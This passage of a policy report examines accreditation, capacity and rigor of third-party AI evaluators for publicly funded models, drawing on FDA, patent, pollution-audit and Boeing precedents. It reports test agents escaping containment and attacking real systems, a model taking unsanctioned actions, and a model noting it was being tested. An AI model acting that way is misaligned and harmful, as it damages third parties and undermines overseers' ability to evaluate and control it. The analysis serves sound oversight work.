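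To show with 95% confidence that an outside evaluator catches at least 90% of dangerous models, assessors would have to see it succeed on 29 hidden cases in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. For screening, which takes one to five staff-days per model, that would be 29 to 145 staff-days of work. For full evaluations it would be 10 to 32 person-years, so for those the assessors would have to judge the evaluator's methods and staff instead of its results.

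### What exists in Britain and the United States

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems: accrediting the firms, certifying their methods, or certifying the individuals who work for them. The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Technical standards for testing AI were still developing, and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

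UKAS has since granted its first accreditation in the field, to the standards body BSI, which can now certify companies' AI management systems against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate shows that a company has sound procedures for governing its AI, but not whether a particular model can plan a cyberattack.

A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, is working on the roadmap's plans, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, lead the measurement work (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*), which could eventually produce the missing standard for testing models. The government also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which was due to take its first applications in spring 2026.

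The United States has an accrediting body inside NIST but apparently no federal programme for accrediting AI evaluators. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models on data nobody else has. The service doesn't grade evaluators, but NIST could use similar data to check their proficiency.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General laboratory standards, none specific to dangerous abilities | The same |
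| Accrediting body | UKAS, for AI management systems only | NIST's programme, with nothing yet for AI evaluation |
| Proficiency check | None for AI evaluators | None for AI evaluators |
| Scope | Certifying management systems | California must set criteria by January 2028 |
| Surveillance and withdrawal | Only for certifiers of management systems | California must write suspension rules by January 2028 |

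### Who could do the work

The UK government counted 524 companies in AI assurance, with about 12,500 employees, but independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. They offer services such as bias audits and risk assessments, and probably few of them employ anyone who could build a cyber range or judge an answer about virology. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

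*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to regulate AI auditors, quotes a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations that calls the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups opposed the bill, so they had a reason to stress the point. But a small number of specialists do most of the independent testing for dangerous abilities.

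| Evaluator | Speciality | Main sources of money | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task AI agents can complete | Donations | Free access and computing credits from developers |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by models | Grants and contracts | Developers are clients |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Venture capital and contracts | Developers are clients |
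| SecureBio | Biological threats | Grants and donations | Works with developers on tests |
| Scale AI | Benchmarks, among other products | Sales of training data to developers | Meta owns about 49% |

METR, a California charity that doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. Apollo Research, in London, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it, so an evaluator can still criticize a developer that is its client. Irregular raised $80 million from investors in September 2025 and has contributed cyber tests to the safety reports of several large developers. Meta bought a stake in Scale AI for about $14 billion in June 2025, so any test that Scale runs on a rival's model could raise doubts.

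METR's work shows how much a charity can depend on the companies it examines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, during a cyber test. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. That is about fifty times the estimated token cost of running AISI's capture-the-flag suite and two cyber ranges on one model. METR also had to do the analysis with a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack.

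An evaluator would depend less on the developer when testing a university's model, because it could run the weights itself using computing hours that officials had held back from the project's allocation. A conflict of interest would be most likely when a start-up using a public machine competes with one of the evaluator's commercial clients.

The specialists probably have enough people to test today's public-compute models, if they wanted the work. Under the combined sorting rule, the high estimate for NAIRR and the AIRR together was 90 models to screen and 20 to evaluate fully each year. Fully evaluating those 20 would take 7 to 22 testers. METR, Apollo and Irregular do not appear to publish comparable staff figures, but if they had 100 technical staff between them, which may be generous, the work would take 7% to 22% of their time. At AISI's labour costs, the 20 evaluations would cost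 £1.5 million to £4.7 million a year. Private firms would charge more, since they pay industry salaries and need a profit.

Outside evaluators may not want the work. METR studies the most capable agents, and its staff would learn little from testing a model fine-tuned to read medical scans. The 90 screenings would suit smaller firms better, because the screenings need less expertise and a firm that won the whole contract could reuse one set-up for every model. University departments, some of which already supply material for CAISI's benchmarks, could also test models from other universities.

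### When the tests escape

Outside evaluators also have to run dangerous tests without hurting anyone. In 2026, during tests that involved Irregular, models from Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies. Irregular specialises in cyber testing and is better funded than most of its competitors, but this did not prevent the failures. AISI is part of government, and its own agents still attacked real people in July. Both episodes were failures of containment, not evidence that the test scores were wrong.

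Accreditation would let a government demand evidence of containment before the first test. Assessors could ask the evaluator to show that an agent can't reach the internet, or can reach only approved addresses. They could also set up a fake outside target and time how long staff take to notice an attack on it. AISI took three days to notice its agents' behaviour in July, and a standard could require detection within minutes or hours.

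Responsibility is harder to settle when several organisations share a test. The developer may supply the model, the evaluator the simulated network, and a cloud company the machines. The internet may be left unblocked if each assumes that another has blocked it. The evaluator's accreditation should name one person who confirms the network settings before every run and has the authority to stop it. The evaluator should also have to report any escape to the accrediting body, which could suspend the evaluator's accreditation for cyber tests while letting it continue with question sets.

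### New laws that need the same people

Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies the same revenue and compute thresholds as California's law on frontier models. A developer that fails to hire one risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

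The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor also examines internal controls, such as who has the authority to carry out that plan. An evaluation instead measures what a model can do. But the law requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so developers will look for them among the same few specialists who do evaluations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

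California has taken a voluntary approach, in which nobody has to hire a state-designated auditor. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider certain grounds for suspending an auditor, including conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, according to the text on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page.

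Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to get their models certified. One would have made certification a defence in lawsuits over injuries, and another would have led courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Lawmakers also dropped a commission that would have written safety standards, and told the agency and its working groups to identify existing standards.

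The other law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a laboratory that tested a university model's knowledge of chemistry wouldn't have to register.

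Keeping a register of auditors costs money too. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, gives the agency's own estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year. At the top of that range, California would spend as much on supervising auditors as Congress gives CAISI for all its work.

The White House accord's clause on external auditors or evaluators increases demand for them, but the signatories have no official list to choose from because there is no federal accreditation scheme.

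Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license outside auditors. Large developers would have to undergo audits twice a year, and CAISI's director could order extra ones, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors argue that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

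| Rule | Who must hire an auditor | What the auditor checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue over $500 million | Compliance and internal controls, yearly | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system, by choice | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Controls required by state law | January 2029 |
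| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | For the companies to settle | Signed in September 2026 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Compliance and risk management, twice a year | If Congress passes it |

Licensing auditors would give CAISI a large new job. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its duties under the draft would include setting qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, reviewing every audit, referring violations to the attorney general and disciplining bad auditors. With eight large developers, CAISI would receive 16 audit reports a year, plus any the director ordered. CAISI has 30 to 40 staff and would have to take some of them off testing to read the reports.

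That may not happen soon. In July, Transformer reported that the representatives had not formally introduced the bill and that a provision overriding state laws had nearly ended its chances in that Congress. It added that lawmakers could revive the licensing section after the November elections. Even then, the auditors would have limited power, because the draft doesn't require companies to follow their recommendations.

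If eight companies fell under both the Illinois law and the federal draft, they would need 24 audits a year. No one has published how long such an audit takes, but if each needed as much labour as a full evaluation, the 24 audits would occupy between 8 and 26 people, slightly more people than the 20 full evaluations of public-compute models would need. The companies could reduce the load by using one audit to satisfy several laws, and SB 813 directs California's agency to allow this where practicable.

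Demand for evaluators could also shift from auditing procedures to testing models. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for requiring qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company's proposed framework includes government or pooled funding to help new evaluators get started. If Congress adopted a testing requirement like this, frontier developers could outbid universities for testers' time.

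### Two designs for the market

One way to protect university models from being outbid would be to have someone other than the developer assign the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that volunteer, and assign an auditor to each. Auditors couldn't win business by being lenient, because developers would no longer choose them. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which makes it riskier to leave the work to an agency alone.

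The proposal depends on companies opting in, which those with the most to hide have the least reason to do. Allocation agreements for public compute could avoid this problem by requiring every project to use the clearinghouse. The National Science Foundation or UKRI would pay a fee for each model, and the clearinghouse would send the model to an evaluator accredited for the relevant tests and unconnected to the university. The clearinghouse could also require evaluators to reserve part of their time for university work as a condition of accreditation.

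The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has worked on what an audit should contain. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with about $7.5 million. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level lasts a limited time and relies heavily on what the company chooses to show. They recommend the next level, which gives auditors more private information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest levels, auditors would monitor a company continuously, with checks strong enough to detect deliberate deception.

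These levels would help accrediting bodies set the scope of each accreditation, since an evaluator could qualify for the lowest level before attempting the others. AVERI's scheme is meant for companies, though. Auditors could start with better access to a public-compute project than companies usually give them, through the operator's logs and the terms of the allocation. That access might make a short test more revealing than a long one without it. AVERI contributes standards but doesn't plan to sell audits itself, so it doesn't add to the number of testers.

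### Two warnings from other industries

The United States has used accredited laboratories to test encryption products since 1995, when NIST and its Canadian counterpart started the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use software or hardware modules validated by the programme. A manufacturer pays one of about twenty accredited laboratories to test its module. The laboratory sends a report to government reviewers, who return questions and then issue a certificate.

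In an early NIST survey of 164 modules, laboratory testing uncovered security flaws in 80 (49%). But the queue moved from the laboratories to the government. By 2024, manufacturers commonly reported waiting more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had finished. NIST introduced interim certificates, which last two years instead of the usual five, and began a project to automate more of the review. Adding laboratories would not have shortened the queue, because they would have sent more reports to the same few reviewers.

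AISI could end up in the same position. Suppose outside evaluators did all 144 tests a year that an AIRR of 4,000 projects might need, and AISI took two staff-weeks to review each report. It would need about six reviewers, compared with 50 to 157 testers if it did the evaluations itself, but it would have to hire the six before the reports arrived. Alternatively, it could review only the reports on biological models and a random fifth of the rest. If none were biological, that would take little more than one reviewer. Evaluators would not know which of the other reports AISI would check, so they would have a reason to do every evaluation properly.

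The European Union had too few qualified testing bodies when it tightened its rules on medical devices. Manufacturers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. After a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU adopted a new regulation in 2017. It applied from May 2021 and required notified bodies to qualify again under tougher rules. By the start of 2023 only about three dozen had qualified, compared with about 80 notified bodies a decade earlier.

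By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. According to the European Commission, a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 21,000 older certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, to keep hospitals from running out of equipment.

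The EU raised the standard for testers and the demand for tests at the same time. A testing condition on public compute could avoid this by starting only after a minimum number of evaluators were accredited, and by covering the riskiest fields first. The Illinois legislature left 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. Certifying a cybersecurity product under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average, according to Britain's roadmap, and evaluators can't begin to qualify until someone has written a standard for them.

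### Tests that outsiders cannot hold

Some test material is too dangerous or too secret to give to a private firm. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains correct answers about making pathogens. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is also classified. Sharing even harmless private questions with ten evaluators would create ten more places from which they could leak.

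Britain has a partial precedent in CHECK, a scheme under which the National Cyber Security Centre approves private companies to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. Their staff need security clearance. AISI could use a similar scheme for cyber tests. American companies can also obtain clearance for their premises, but foreign ownership complicates it, which could be a problem for an evaluator based in London or Tel Aviv. Clearance often takes months, and a small firm may not be able to keep paying specialists while they wait.

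Secure enclaves can help when neither the evaluator nor the model's developer wants to reveal its material. An enclave is a protected area of a computer where a program can use data without the machine's owner seeing it. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for AI evaluation, according to the UK government. An evaluator could run secret questions against a secret model and see only the score. Without the model's answers, however, it might not notice a scoring mistake.

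Universities' models are easier to deal with, because officials can send the model to the institute instead of sending secret questions to an outside evaluator. The evaluator would do the screening, the elicitation and the tests that use unclassified material, whether public or private. The institute would run its secret question sets on its own machines and tell the evaluator only whether the model had done clearly better than its base model.

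If the institute spent two staff-weeks per model on the secret tests and two more reviewing the evaluator's report, 144 models a year would occupy 12 or 13 people. AISI could probably find them among its existing staff, though biologists would be harder to spare.

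## When does testing become a rubber stamp?

Testing becomes a rubber stamp when testers pass nearly every model regardless of risk, so that a pass carries almost no information. This can happen at an institute or an accredited firm when overloaded testers no longer have time to find problems but keep issuing passes. Outsiders will find it hard to spot, because careful testers also pass nearly every model when dangerous ones are rare.

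### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after it has passed a test. Here it means dividing the number of dangerous models that pass by the number of all models that pass. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous and the test never fails a harmless one. Among 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models lets 10 through:

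10 / (10 + 9,900) ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

A test that catches 10% of them lets 90 through:

90 / (90 + 9,900) ≈ 0.009, or about 1 in 111

The stronger test cuts the risk tenfold. The weaker test barely reduces it, yet the developer receives the same pass. An official who mistook the weaker test for the stronger one would underestimate the risk ninefold.

A stricter test isn't necessarily more informative. If 100 of 10,000 models were dangerous, and a test failed 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones, 10 dangerous and 990 harmless models would pass. A model that passed would still have a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous. Officials learn much from a pass only if dangerous models are much less likely to pass than harmless ones.

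Outsiders can learn little about a test's rigor from its pass rate alone. In this example, the stronger test passes 99.1% of models and the weaker one 99.9%. Even with the stronger test, an institute would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing 331 models in a row. At 15 evaluations a year, AISI would take 22 years to reach a run of passes long enough to look suspicious, so outsiders have to judge the testing by the testers' working conditions instead. Other kinds of official review offer evidence on how much time reviewers need and on who should choose and pay them.

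### Reviewers who run short of time

The FDA accepted review deadlines in return for user fees, and these deadlines let researchers study the effects of time pressure. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They first reported severe safety problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label.

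The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had also omitted many. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the dispute has been about the data and other differences between the two groups. The FDA's count showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

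Carpenter returned to the question with a longer run of data that included years before the deadlines existed. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers suspected that the final stage suffered most, when the FDA settles the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks. They explained that an agency might accept these harms to meet a deadline because everyone can see a missed deadline, and it can quickly cost the agency money, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and may never be traced to the decision.

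Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that the 2012 data set contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so he had an institutional interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the corrections wrong. Another analysis, of 222 new medicines, supports Carpenter. It found that medicines approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), as reported in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Almost half of those events were safety communications, which are milder than withdrawals or black box warnings.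 The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Reviewers also seem to hurry when no official deadline applies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, more than double the average share of the other months. Drugs approved in December, at the end of a month or just before a national holiday had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The December drugs were no more complex than the rest, and companies did not appear to have timed their applications to arrive then.

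Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. Regulators approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, and drugs from those busy Decembers had still more adverse effects. They roughly estimate that the rush caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from the approvals, and reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure because popular drugs attract more of them. But an AI institute would face similar surges when compute allocations expire or a conference deadline approaches.

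Patent examiners provide a much larger sample. The US Patent Office allows them a set number of hours per application, and each promotion cuts the allowance by 10% to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014 working paper, final version 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications. It compared examiners with their own earlier records, which removed the lasting differences between strict and lenient people.

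As patent examiners' time per application roughly halved, the grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the adjustment for examiners' experience. The patent office granted 68% of applications in the sample. Examiners with less time did less searching for earlier inventions themselves. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Owners were less likely to renew the resulting patents, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests some of the extra patents were weak.

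The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they state a reason to reject the application. This makes the time pressure worse, because an examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent.

Some of the rise in the grant rate may have other causes. Examiners who reach GS-14 can sign off on their own decisions, so less supervision could explain part of the last increase. But the rate also rose after promotions that left supervision unchanged. In *Patent examiner specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2019) challenged the assumption that the office assigns applications to examiners at random within a field. They found that examiners specialise and that the more specialised ones grant fewer patents. This would distort the comparison only if the mix of applications an examiner receives changes after promotion. After Frakes and Wasserman adjusted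 for changes in technology and type of applicant, the rise fell from 19 points to 14. They also had to assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, because the data record grants and not mistakes.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Extra time doesn't help if the reviewer has a reason not to find problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of an alternative with 473 plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

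The researchers assigned auditors at random to the plants in the treatment group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated about a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors in the control group to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants in the treatment group then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

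The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about an AI model, because a second person can measure the same chimney the same way. A second evaluator can rerun a model on the same tasks, but will find it harder to tell whether the first tried hard enough to find the model's best performance.

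The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets approved staff at aircraft makers check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the staff who did this work at the company. During the approval of the 737 MAX, the FAA left Boeing to assess MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

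The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing employees created conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. About 45 people at the FAA oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees, or about one for every 33, which left little time to find what each of them had missed.

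Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it at large aircraft makers. It can't delegate findings on critical design features until its staff have checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also penalises companies that interfere with these employees, and it stops the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting certification deadlines. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, but a manufacturing fault caused it, so the accident is weak evidence on whether the design reforms worked.

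A supercomputing centre that tested its own users' models would have a conflict of interest similar to Boeing's, because it would be clearing work it had an interest in promoting. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists is closer to Gujarat's reformed system, because developers could not choose their auditor. The agency that grants the compute could also pick the evaluator, but its officials would need to accept that some projects they funded will fail.

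### How long evaluators get with AI models

Developers decide when outside evaluators see a model, and sometimes leave them little time to test it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its newest models from months to days, for both its own staff and outside groups. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

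METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. It warned that its tests were brief and used only simple agent software, and that the models could probably do better with more elicitation. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025, according to Time. In 2026, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

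Apollo Research also had little time to test another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's safety report, Apollo received an early version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantially more experiments.

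A simple calculation shows how much a short test could miss. Suppose a team catches 90% of dangerous models in eight weeks and is equally likely in every week to find a danger it hasn't yet found. After t weeks it has caught this share:

1 − 0.1^(t/8)

| Time for testing | Dangerous models caught | Risk after a pass, if 1 in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 weeks | 58% | 1 in 236 |
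| 12 days | 39% | 1 in 163 |
| 1 week | 25% | 1 in 133 |
| 2 working days | 11% | 1 in 112 |

On these assumptions, a two-day test is about as weak as the 10% test in the earlier example. The table may overstate the value of short tests, because the first days are spent on access and setup. Or it may understate their value, because testers can prepare before a model arrives and the dangers that are easiest to find appear early. A company could also shorten its evaluators' access without changing what it publishes, unless the evaluators state how long they had.

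Some findings do lead developers to change their products. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. After Apollo advised against releasing the early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, which it found in its own tests to be much less prone to the behaviour.

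Even careful testing can become a formality if nobody has to act on the findings. Developers seem to act on them most readily when they can fix the problem without much delay. There appears to be no public case in which a finding by AISI or CAISI alone stopped a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took unsanctioned actions in AISI's simulations, though it isn't clear whether the company had AISI's results before it decided. CAISI's test seems to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Anthropic's new model in June 2026.

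### What light testing can still do

Supporters of light testing could reply that it is useful even when a pass means little. Developers may behave better because they know someone will look. The government learns which models exist and roughly what they can do, and testers build skills they will need for more dangerous models later.

The evidence from Gujarat weakens the claim about deterrence. Plants there had faced audits for years, but most still exceeded the particle limit, and emissions fell only after the audits became more accurate. A weak test may deter academics more than it deterred the plants, because losing future compute would damage a career and a university wouldn't want to be known for a dangerous release. But if the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, a team that knowingly submits one still has a 90% chance of passing. Light testing would do more to remind honest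 researchers to check their training data than to deter such a team.

The claim about information is stronger, because a failure can be informative even when a pass isn't. Suppose a light test catches 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 models were dangerous, the test would fail 10 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so a model that failed would have a 9% chance of being dangerous, up from 1%. That would justify a closer look. CAISI's fairly light assessment of GLM-5.2 exposed the model's weak safeguards. Officials can use such findings if the institute reports what it measured and doesn't present the result as a general clearance.

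Practice does make reviewers better. In a 2017 comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman reported that an examiner's grant rate falls the longer she stays at one grade, which fits the idea that she learns to build better grounds for rejection. But the next promotion gives her less time and pushes the rate up again. After examiners reached GS-14, their grant rate fell by about 2 percentage points over five or six years, while the promotions from GS-7 onwards had raised it by up to 19 points. AI testers would also learn from light tests, but probably not enough to make up for having half the time. They would learn less about elicitation and long agent tasks, which light tests mostly leave out.

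Light testing therefore has some value for raising alarms, but calling a result a "pass" is dangerous because a minister could cite it to defend a release, or a university could cite it to a journalist. The institute could avoid this by reporting only which tests it ran, for how long, and whether the model did better than its base model.

### Safeguards and what they cost

An institute can guard against rubber-stamping by checking its own work, though this leaves less time for other tests. In the high estimate of today's load, NAIRR and the AIRR together produce 90 models a year to screen, 20 of which need a full evaluation. The other 70 pass the screening, and about two of those are dangerous in that estimate.

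Random full audits would show how often the screening misses something. The institutes could fully evaluate four of the 70 models, chosen by lottery, in 64 to 200 staff-weeks. Even if a full evaluation always caught a dangerous model, four audits would have only an 11% chance of catching at least one of the two. A 50% chance would require about 20 audits, which would double the number of full evaluations. A few audits a year would mostly build up evidence about the screening and discourage developers from tuning a model to pass it. The institutes would also have to finish these audits before the teams publish their weights.

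Repeat checks work better on outside evaluators, because the institute can compare two results for the same model, allowing for ordinary variation between runs. If accredited firms did the 20 full evaluations, the institute could choose four in secret and rerun the question sets and agent tasks. This would take 16 to 48 staff-weeks a year, including access and setup, or about one person at most. Reruns with the same prompts would not test how well the firms elicit a model's abilities. A better check on that would be to give the firms models with known dangerous skills without identifying them.

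Publishing pass rates would take perhaps two to four staff-weeks a year, but to be useful the rates need context. For each class of model, a table could show how many the institute tested and passed, the median days and staff-weeks per model, whether the testers had the weights, and how many of the hidden dangerous models they caught. If the time per model fell by half while the pass rate rose, outsiders would have reason to question the testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration shares its crash test data with the public, as ABC News notes, whereas CAISI has stopped publishing its research and its officials now report informally to the White House. The director of the NSA decides when to share assessments from the classified hacking tests with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office.

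An institute also needs a verdict of "insufficient time to assess", so that testers don't have to pass or fail a model without evidence. Writing up this verdict would take a day or less, but the institute would first have to publish the minimum time and access for each kind of test. Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 is a precedent. The allocation agreement should treat the verdict the same as no test, or developers would have a reason to submit models late. The institute should also publish how often it gives the verdict, because an overworked team could use it to clear its backlog.

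The agreement also has to specify what happens when a deadline expires. The voluntary framework in the June executive order doesn't make a release wait for the result. A testing condition could copy the patent system and allow the release when time runs out, but an understaffed institute could then pass models without looking at them. If the model had to wait indefinitely, a student could lose a year because of a queue that someone else caused.

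Officials could reduce that harm by holding back only the weights. When the deadline passed, the team could still publish its paper and offer the model through a website with safeguards, where it could shut the model down later. The institute would get one extension of fixed length. After that, a named official would have to decide, with written reasons, whether the team could publish the weights, so that someone would be responsible for any release without a test. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which regulators would re-review some of the approvals made in busy periods before they became final.

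| Safeguard | Staff-weeks a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random full audits of four screened models | 64–200 | 16–50 for each evaluation |
| Repeat runs of four outside evaluations | 16–48 | Access, setup and automated tests only |
| Published pass rates with times and access | 2–4 | Assumed |
| "Insufficient time to assess" verdicts | Under 4 | A day or less for each of at most 20 models |
| No pass by default | Spare capacity | Depends on the longest acceptable wait |

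The first four would take about two to six full-time people, roughly a quarter of the 7 to 22 testers needed for the 20 evaluations. The rule against passing by default could require more staff than all four together, because a small testing service has to keep nearly half its capacity free to keep waits short. Otherwise, its staff would often reach the deadline with the test unfinished. A funding agency could reduce the number of staff needed by staggering the end dates of its allocations, which would spread the models over the year.
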